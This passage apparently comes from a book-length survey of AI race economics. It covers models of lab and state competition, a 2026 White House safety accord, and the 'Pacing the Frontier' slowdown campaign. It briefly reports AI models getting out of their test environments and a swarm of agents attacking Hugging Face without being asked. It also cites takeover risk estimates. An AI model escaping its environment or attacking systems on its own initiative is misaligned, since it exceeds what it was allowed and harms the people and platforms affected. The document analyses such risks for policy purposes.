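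The split also changes with the level of danger. In a lower-risk case, Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which was the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. The common rule then leaves a risk of 3.8%, so racing adds 21 percentage points instead of 69. Removing the prize's reward for speed closes 69% of that gap if it comes first and 20% if it comes second. The average is 44%, so the uncounted danger explains more of the gap.

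The prize explains less of the gap in the 25% case because of how Gan sets κ, so this result isn't evidence that prizes matter less when AI is safer. In both cases, Gan chooses the κ that makes the labs race with a 50% research share, and a weaker reward is enough when there is less danger to hold them back. The κ implied by the 25% case is about 0.01, so a one-year lead would multiply a lab's odds by only about 1.1. If a lead were worth as much as in the main case, labs facing a 25% risk would choose a research share above 50%, and the prize would explain more of the gap.

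### Restraint, required safety work and open publication

If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace on its own, the other two cut their research shares only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. By the payoff formula, the restrained lab's chance of the prize drops from a third to about 1% and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's expected payoff more than doubles. If one lab makes a milder cut, to a research share of 10%, the risk falls to 68%. That is 30% of the reduction from all three making the same cut, which would lower the risk to 52%.

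When one lab holds back, its rivals might not slow down at all. Their odds of winning the prize improve, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to slow down. But they are also closer to an even contest between two labs, in which a month's lead shifts the odds the most, and that gives them a reason to speed up. Gan shows that if the lab holds back slightly, its two rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times B and speed up if it is worth less. In the main case, the prize is worth exactly three times B.

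A voluntary pledge by all three labs to keep to the common rule would not hold either, because each lab would gain by breaking it. At the common rule's pace, another month is worth only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% that a racing lab requires.

Requiring more safety work reduces the risk, but labs offset part of the benefit by speeding up. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, safety researchers would learn about 1.6 times as fast, and each month of delay would remove less danger. Racing labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75.0% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1%. Labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If researchers learned 25% more from each month of it, the risk would fall to 63% at the old pace, but only to 66%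 after the labs sped up.

The offset is probably too large. When labs put 75% of their computing power into research and 25% into safety, they have none left for customers. They can do without customers only because the payoff formula gives no value to revenue earned along the way. A company that has to pay for its chips could not speed up that much, so a required safety share might work better in practice than in the model.

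More surprisingly, the labs would voluntarily choose the common rule's pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would advance together, so no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would also bring forward every other lab's arrival. The gains would then spread as evenly as the danger, as in the four-bloc example when f is 1, where dividing the choice among the blocs changes nothing.

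Actual releases fall well short of full publication. Labs publish after a delay, which gives them a head start, and they keep some research private, which restores a reason to race. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish. Relying on full publication instead of a speed limit would still require enforcement, because someone would have to make sure that no lab held findings back.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

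On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia.

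Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
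- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the auditors' reports.

Companies should also ensure their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments. The companies will meet regularly to set safety standards.

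The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though according to its text, over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the Accord as formalizing the industry's self-regulation. Amodei, whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

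The Accord does not limit how fast labs develop AI, so in the model each lab gains as much from speeding up as before, and Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race. The audits can still lower the risk if they lead to more or better safety work. But even the 25% safety share, five times the baseline, leaves a risk of 53.6%, and the Accord does not require any particular share. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each lab could still choose its own speed.

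This conclusion assumes that audits affect only safety effort. A lab that finds a dangerous flaw may have to delay a model to fix it, and the board committee is supposed to make sure it does. If auditors' findings regularly held up training or releases, the Accord would slow some labs more than others, an effect the model leaves out. It will be hard for outsiders to judge whether this happens, because the companies do not have to publish their audit results.

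### How far to trust the numbers

Gan calculates the 69-month duration but takes the 18-month one as an input from the AI Futures Project's scenario, along with the 75% risk and the number of labs. Gan then fits κ so that labs choose the assumed 50% research share. The calculation therefore shows how strong the reward for speed would have to be for labs to race this fast, but not that real labs do. It also shows that, at a 75% risk, discounting and uncounted danger could not produce such a race by themselves.

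The results are sensitive to that reward. If κ were half as large, labs would put 8% of their computing power into research, take 29 months and face a 49% risk. If it were twice as large, they would put in 95%, the most the model allows. Because κ is fitted rather than measured, the model provides little evidence about the actual speed of the race. The common rule's pace is more reliable in this respect because it doesn't depend on κ.

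The estimate depends on how much safety researchers learn from extra time, and there is little evidence on this. The AI Futures Project judged that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan assigns the same reduction to a different policy, a 12-month pause at the start during which safety research continues and computing power stays constant, and acknowledges that this is an assumption. If researchers learned a quarter less per month, racing labs would go to the 95% limit and face an 89% risk, compared with 7.4% under the common rule.

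The model's assumptions about chips are questionable in two ways. In the model, safety researchers learn as much per month from 5% of a lab's computing power at the start as they do 69 months later, when the lab has 2,900 times as much computing power. If safety research benefits from more chips or from better models to study, a slow takeoff could be safer than the model implies. Labs also might not be able to pay for a 2,900-fold expansion if their models improved so slowly, and with fewer chips a research share of 0.06% would take much longer than 69 months.

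The results under the common rule are less sensitive to the length of the takeoff. If a takeoff would last between 9 and 36 months at full speed, the rule stretches it to between 63 and 84 months and leaves a risk of 4% to 10%. The race is harder to calibrate, because if a full-speed takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no value of κ would keep labs at a 50% research share. Each lab would do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as possible.

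The prize also fails to explain the race when the danger is low. When the risk at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and uncounted danger are enough to push labs past 50% without the prize. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the figure in the model should be higher than these, because the model assumes that a full-speed takeoff actually happens. But anyone who puts the risk of even such a takeoff at 10% cannot use these results to blame the race on the prize.

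The estimate also leaves out foreign labs. A rule that bound only American companies would give foreign competitors 51 extra months to catch up, and American labs would still fear losing to them.

Finally, the common rule maximizes the labs' payoff and leaves out everyone else's. Consumers would wait longer for better AI, though nearly 95% of a growing stock of chips would be serving them in the meantime. Bystanders could lose their lives in a catastrophe, not just a business. A planner who counted these effects would use a rule of the same form, accepting another month of delay as long as V exceeded the fraction of the future's value that people lose by waiting. For the labs, that fraction is 0.25% a month.

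Both planners from the earlier models would put the loss from a month's delay lower. Bostrom's planner expects one person in 40 to die in each year of waiting, or about 0.2% a month, so it would choose nearly the same pace as the labs' common rule. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, Jones's planner with risk aversion of 2 would go slower still, because a month without AI forgoes only about 0.02% of the future's value, even if AI would make consumption unlimited. Whether 69 months is about right for the public or too fast therefore depends largely on whether AI will extend people's lives.

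## When self-interested rivals slow down without a planner

In Gan's race, a pledge to keep to the common rule fails because each lab chooses its pace once, so nobody can respond when a rival breaks its word. Real labs watch each other and can change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can do this and the danger is great enough, they can slow down to a safe speed without a government or planner forcing them to, even if they care only about profit.

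### Two firms that can react to each other

Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability, A, is the total of its past progress. Safety, X, stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions. It advances at a constant speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety:

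D = max(A₁, A₂) − X.

If D is zero or less, there is no danger. Above zero there is a hazard rate, which may rise with D, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂),

where α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits and β, which is smaller, how much its rival's progress lowers them. There is no prize at a finish line. A lead simply pays for as long as it lasts.

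Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, which means going at full speed in every situation, with pacing, which means holding capabilities back so that safety can keep up. Two pacing firms that are level advance at speed g once they reach the safety threshold, which keeps the danger at zero. If they are already above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless it is so far behind that waiting isn't worth the lost growth. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader does whatever suits it best, which may be to slow down and let the other draw level.

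The main numerical example measures time in abstract units. If one unit is ten years, a firm at full speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Firms discount future profits by 30% a year, and safety advances at half the firms' full speed. When the firms race from the safety threshold, the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 3.2 percentage points every year.

Fudenberg and Koh define an effective hazard to compare such a rising hazard with the gains from speed. It is the constant hazard rate that would make a race from the safety threshold worth the same to a firm as it is under the actual, changing rate. In the example, the effective hazard is 9% a year.

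### When firms race, pace or could do either

Suppose that both firms slow down from full speed to the speed of safety. Each firm's profits then grow by 5% a year instead of 10%, so slowing down together is worthwhile if it removes an effective hazard of more than 5%. In symbols, this cutoff is

(1 − g)(α − β).

A leader that slows down while its rival races on gives up more. Its own progress now adds 10% a year to its profits instead of 20%, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down alone, for as long as its lead lasts, is therefore worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above 10%, or

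(1 − g)α.

These cutoffs divide the possible outcomes into three regions. The table measures each firm's expected payoff in years of its current profit, starting with both firms on the safety threshold:

| Effective hazard | Both race forever | Both pace forever | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.35 | 4.00 | Racing only |
| 9% a year | 3.45 | 4.00 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% a year | 3.13 | 4.00 | Pacing only |

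At 3%, no agreement to pace can last, because either firm can switch to full speed and get at least 4.35 whatever the other does. At 9%, a firm that breaks away gains nothing, because its rival sees it at once and speeds up too, leaving both with 3.45 instead of 4.

But at 9%, racing is also an equilibrium. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold, one year of full-speed progress ahead of its rival. If it races, it gets 3.45. If it slows down, the rival catches up in two years, and the leader's payoff is 3.70 if both pace from then on, but only 3.40 if the rival keeps racing. So whether the leader does better by slowing down depends on what it expects its rival to do two years later.

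The risk of disaster depends heavily on that expectation. With the hazard in the example, two firms that race from the threshold have a 33% chance of disaster within five years and an 80% chance within ten. If they pace instead, they face no danger, even though their technology and selfish aims are the same.

In this middle region, rivals will slow down without a planner if each has reason to believe the other will too. A public promise can provide that reason if each firm is better off keeping it when the other does. The same promise would not work at 3%, where each firm would rather race.

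More danger can therefore lead to a better outcome, as in Currie's race. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 3% a year, both firms race, and the chance of disaster within ten years is 26%. If the hazard is 12%, they pace, and the chance is zero.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on the whole history of the race, not only on where the firms stand now. The kind of threat that worked for Ann and Ben in their weekly exams can then sustain pacing. If either firm departs from the safe speed, both race from then on. Even with much more general profit functions, this threat sustains pacing exactly when both firms would rather pace forever than race forever, provided the hazard never gets so high that the threat stops being believable.

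With so many possible strategies, there may be other equilibria that are neither pure racing nor pure pacing. Fudenberg and Koh can still put a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date in these equilibria. A firm on the safety threshold can always guarantee itself the payoff from racing, and it can often guarantee more by pausing, because its rival also wants to avoid disaster and may use the pause to wait for safety. No equilibrium can leave the firms with less than these guarantees, which rules out the most dangerous paths. The ceiling applies if safety advances at more than half of full speed and the firms discount the future at a rate above α. It is never higher than the risk from an outright race, but it may equal it.

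### What makes restraint easier

Faster safety progress favors pacing because firms that keep to the safe speed give up less growth. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed instead of half, a race would also be less dangerous, and the effective hazard in the example would fall from 9% to 5.4%. But the cutoff above which only pacing is an equilibrium would fall further, from 10% to 5%, so the firms would pace, where before they might have either raced or paced. However, if the hazard rises slowly enough as the firms pull ahead, racing is still an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

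Patience makes firms less willing to race when the hazard rises over time. If the firms discounted future profits by 20% a year instead of 30%, they would care more about the high hazard rates of later years, and the effective hazard would rise from 9% to 11%, which is also enough to rule out racing. If the hazard is constant, patience does not change the cutoffs. A company that fears running out of money, or a manager who expects to leave soon, may discount future profits heavily.

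So far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Real labs use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. Until it is deployed, the capability is hidden from the rival and brings neither profit nor danger. A firm can now race in secret, and with a two-year delay it is a full year of progress ahead by the time its rival notices. The rival then races too but never closes the gap, so the cheater's profits stay about a tenth higher than they would be in an even race.

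How long a delay restraint can survive depends on the danger. With a constant hazard above the threshold and the other numbers as before, their formula gives these limits:

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest delay at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 5% a year or less | None |
| 6% a year | 10.5 months |
| 7% a year | 2 years |
| 9% a year | 6 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any delay |

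These limits are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, the limits for 6%, 7% and 9% would shrink to about one, two and seven months.

Teams were safer when they knew less in *Racing to the Precipice*, where they move once and can use information only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Here a firm can also use information to respond when a rival speeds up, and expecting that response keeps both firms slow. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, and suggest using outside evaluators who work inside the company, such as staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

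### Why restrained firms may still choose the wrong speed

Firms in this model count a disaster only as lost profit. If the hazard is 3%, both race. Racing instead of pacing earns them a combined extra 0.7 years of one firm's current profit. At the same discount rate, everyone else loses 0.3 years of whatever a disaster would take from them annually. If faster AI brought the public no benefit, a planner would stop the race if that annual loss were worth more than 2.3 times one firm's annual profit. A disaster that killed many people would cause a far larger loss than that.

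Profitable cooperation need not be safe either. If profits grow quickly enough compared with discounting and danger, two firms can both earn more by taking turns developing above the safety threshold than by pacing. A planner who counted the public's losses might forbid this arrangement.

Self-interested firms can also be too cautious. Pacing firms accept no risk, but Bostrom's planner would accept some to bring forward a cure for aging. The firms value the people whom earlier cures would save only as customers. Self-interested restraint is therefore safer than a race, but it matches the planner's optimum only by coincidence.

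The model also makes restraint look easier than it is. It has only two firms, so each has only one rival to watch. Both know exactly where the safety threshold is, and there is no danger as long as they go no faster than safety research. Real labs have no agreed measure of how far safety research has come, so one lab's cautious pace may look to another like a broken promise.

### How people behave in an experimental race

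In an equilibrium, everyone correctly predicts how the others will behave, but paid participants in an online experiment often failed to reach the better outcome even when it was available. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did.

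The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

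The table shows the expected points of players who make the same choice in every round, along with how often the real participants chose Unsafe from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Safe player against an Unsafe one | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 55.8% |
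| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56.4% |

Two players do better by both staying safe once the maximum risk is above 13.2%. For players who never vary their choice, both staying safe is an equilibrium above 51.5%, and both being unsafe is an equilibrium up to 92.1%. The groups with a maximum risk of 60% and 90% therefore faced the same problem as Fudenberg and Koh's firms in the middle region, where either outcome can sustain itself. In the 90% group, a pair that always chose Safe would have earned more than eight times as much as one that always chose Unsafe, yet participants chose Unsafe more than half the time.

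Always playing Safe is also a poor strategy if the other player can respond to it. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that someone who plays Unsafe once and Safe afterward beats an always-safe opponent by half a step at very little risk. When they add strategies that copy the opponent's last move, always playing Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90% risk, the only equilibrium strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent, while at 10% and 60% the equilibrium strategies start with Unsafe.

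The experiment did not confirm Fernández Domingos and Han's hypotheses. Participants did not choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices. Participants in the 10% group did choose Unsafe more often than the others in a simple comparison. But the researchers added that group later, and over two thirds of its members were from South Africa, compared with under half in the other groups. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

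The clearest pattern came from an analysis that was not planned in advance. In one of its regressions, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Both restraint and recklessness would spread this way between rivals who react to each other, though the analysis can't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead did not have the same effect.

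This race also differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because a setback hurts only the winner, so a player can avoid it by staying behind, whereas a common disaster hurts the losers too. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition added to the risk-taking. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and versions with up to five players. They found no common strategy among the models, and models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the race.

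### The call to pace the frontier

In 2026, the leaders of several AI companies said that they would like to slow down. Earlier, in July, more than 1,200 people at leading labs had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The think tank IFP later put the number at over 1,300 and summarized the statement as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to pace it is a good way to deal with the danger.

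Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

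Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

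Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

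In the model's terms, these statements could change what each company expects of the others, and the evaluators would shorten how long a company can race undetected. Agreeing on a speed limit is harder. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

#### What critics said

The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors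 are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

His objection is strongest where the danger to profits is small. Below the lower cutoff, an evaluator who reports that a company is racing changes nothing, because its rivals were going to race anyway. In the middle region, the rivals' response is itself a penalty, so an evaluator who makes cheating visible can be useful without any legal power. But rivals will punish only what hurts them, so if labs skimp on precautions that protect the public and not their profits, only a government has reason to object.

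Others doubted the motives or the chances of success. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng 2026) described a rare agreement among the labs but noted that other forces were still pushing them to speed up.

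#### What followed by December

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators, which the White House Accord also encouraged.

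Anthropic also promised that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training its next model. Parekh (2026) says the delay lasted six weeks or more, from November to January, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI also wants to pace AI development, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

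The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the offer was hardly worth commenting on. In response to the September essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50, and that the car needs to stop.

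The arithmetic supports his complaint about the size of the step. Häggström supposes that reaching a critical level of capability will take six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep using older models while they wait.

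Amodei thinks one company's restraint can spread without a law. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, caution brings a commercial benefit that Fudenberg and Koh leave out, and a firm loses less by slowing down than their cutoffs imply. His only evidence is his own experience with practices that are easier to copy than a long delay.

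It is too early to tell whether the labs are pacing. Companies that race only because others do would also call for everyone to slow down, as Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors showed, and so might companies that wanted good publicity. Even if Anthropic's rivals kept racing, that would not rule out pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down first and the follower keeps racing until it catches up. Until then, this looks just like a race in which the leader has made a mistake, and only what the follower does after catching up distinguishes the two.

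## Rival states and the absence of an enforcer

If competition law allowed it, the leading AI companies could sign a contract to slow down, and a court could fine any company that broke it. No court or police force could make the United States or China keep a treaty to slow down, so each government has to consider what would happen to its country if the other side cheated.

States also have more at stake than profit. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that a state wants above all to survive and to stay out of an adversary's power. In its example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which could kill everyone. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence instead, and it considers Chinese military dominance as bad as losing control. It goes ahead, because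 10% is less than 20%. A planner who cared only about human survival would hold back, because if China were equally likely to lose control of its system, the chance of extinction would be 2% instead of 10%.

Armstrong and colleagues called this dislike of a rival's victory enmity, and it can be much stronger between states than between companies. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) suggest that the United States would have accepted less danger in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. The physicist Edward Teller, for example, feared that a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Calculations made this look very unlikely, but he and his colleagues worried until the first test was over. Einstein later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had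 known Germany would fail.

### Deploying first at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that can each deploy AGI at a cost of I. With probability p the AGI is safe, and the state that deployed first gets its whole value, V, while the other gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each state D no matter which of them caused it. The expected payoffs are

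first state to deploy: pV − (1 − p)D − I

other state: −(1 − p)D.

A state that expects its rival to deploy at any moment faces the possible loss of D whether it waits or not. The loss drops out of the comparison, and the state deploys as soon as pV is greater than I. A state that compared deployment with a world where nobody deploys would count its own possible loss, and a planner for both states would count the loss twice. Each of them therefore requires AGI to be worth a different amount:

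racing state: V > I/p

state that counts its own loss: V > (I + (1 − p)D)/p

planner: V > (I + 2(1 − p)D)/p.

Suppose that deployment costs 1, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each state 10. The three thresholds are then 1.25, 3.75 and 6.25. If AGI is worth between 1.25 and 3.75, both states rush to deploy it, although even the winner expects to end up worse off than if neither had. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of a catastrophe raises the top of the range to 6.25 but leaves the bottom at 1.25, so it doesn't deter either state from deploying.

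Jones hoped that two countries could negotiate, because their contest resembles the nuclear standoff. Tan thinks the comparison fails. A country that refrains from a nuclear first strike will probably survive, since its enemy fears retaliation. It can avoid the catastrophe by waiting, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the more reason it has to wait. A country that refrains from deploying AGI gets no such protection if its rival deploys a dangerous system.

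This argument assumes that the rival is certain to deploy. If a state puts the chance at q instead, waiting costs it only q(1 − p)D, and it deploys if

V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − p)D)/p.

With the same numbers as before, and a payoff of zero for both states if neither deploys, the choice looks like this:

| Value of AGI | Payoff to the first state | Payoff to the other | When a state deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
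| 1 | −2.2 | −2 | Never |
| 3 | −0.6 | −2 | If it thinks its rival is more than 30% likely to deploy |
| 5 | +1 | −2 | Always, though the two together lose 1 |
| 7 | +2.6 | −2 | Always, and the planner would too |

When AGI is worth 3, the states can avoid the race if each trusts the other to wait. When it is worth 5, trust doesn't help, because a state gains by deploying even if its rival never would. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. The two results are compatible because RAND's states choose before the race begins and can still expect restraint from each other, while Tan's states are already racing and expect none.

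Tan also finds that the state most worried about its rival's carelessness may race hardest. Suppose a state believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If the rival is certain to deploy, going first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20%. If a catastrophe would cost 10, that reduction is worth 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would go first even if AGI had almost no other value. If a catastrophe would cost 20, the reduction is worth 2. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium". Both states can have it, although they can't both be right about who is safer.

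Here too, the result depends on what the state expects its rival to do. Deploying carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, while waiting carries a risk of 30% times the chance that the rival deploys. Fear of catastrophe is therefore a reason to race only if that chance is above two thirds, and a reason to wait if it is lower.

Tan predicts that even a serious accident would not slow the race, and would speed it up if each state trusted its own safeguards more than its rival's. But after the attack on Hugging Face, the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. Unlike states, though, companies can ask a government to restrict their competitors.

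### Lagging rivals and what they know

Tan's two states are equally advanced. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a race in which one state is behind. Both states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck, and can deploy the technology whenever they like. The most powerful version a state can build is the most likely to win the race and the most likely to cause a disaster. A state that waits until it fully understands the technology can deploy it safely, unless its rival has already won.

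A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows when it will gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits, and losing is e times as bad as a disaster. If it rushes, it has a 20% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses anyway. Rushing is the better choice if

0.2 + 0.6e < e,

which means that e must be above 0.5. If rushing gave it only a 5% chance of winning, e would have to be above 0.8.

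Stafford and colleagues likewise find that a laggard gambles when it is hostile and fairly capable. The race then becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can compete without rushing. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't deploy unless it catches up, so a wide gap is safer. Whether a larger American lead over China would reduce the danger therefore depends on how China would respond to falling further behind.

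Safety research can also backfire in their model. In an example with fairly low hostility, both states can hold back from using the most powerful version if its risk of disaster is above about 20%, but they use it at every stage if the risk is below about 17%. Lowering the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, though a large enough reduction would lower it.

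Emery-Xu and colleagues ask what happens when states know each other's capabilities. They start from the race in *Racing to the Precipice* but let luck affect who wins. If one state's score is ahead by d, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m·d)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, which is a tenth of what complete safety costs, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 99% of the time if m is 50. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a small cut in safety then buys a large increase in the chance of winning.

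When capabilities are public, states compete less if they learn they are far apart in capability, but skimp on safety if they learn they are close. In the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities when m is below about 6. When m is higher, they are safer if each knows only its own.

Two Cold War cases illustrate how revealing capabilities might slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped to discourage the Americans, but they believed they were behind and hurried to build more. By 1961 the Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. By 1965 they had over 1,000. If the Soviets had revealed their true capabilities, they might have prevented the buildup. The launch of the Sputnik satellite,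 by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite four months later. These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, because there is only one for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals.

A lead probably becomes more decisive as a technology nears completion. American, Soviet and German physicists still published important work on nuclear fission around 1940, when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need, and secrecy came later. Openness may therefore help early in an AI race and do harm near the end. Tan reaches a similar conclusion about inspections. If they show that a rival is years from AGI, the leader has time to be careful, but if they show that the leader has nearly built it, the rival may deploy an unsafe system first.

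### Would slowing down hand victory to a rival?

The case for racing rests on the belief that superintelligence would bring military dominance. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". That year Amodei called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. If a less careful or more authoritarian rival will go ahead anyway, an American slowdown leaves the danger in place, gives the rival control of the technology, and may increase the risk of catastrophe.

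Supporters of this view can also favor safety, because a country with a lead can spend time on precautions. The August 2026 article *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead over China to gain time and leverage, while developing the technology to verify an agreement.

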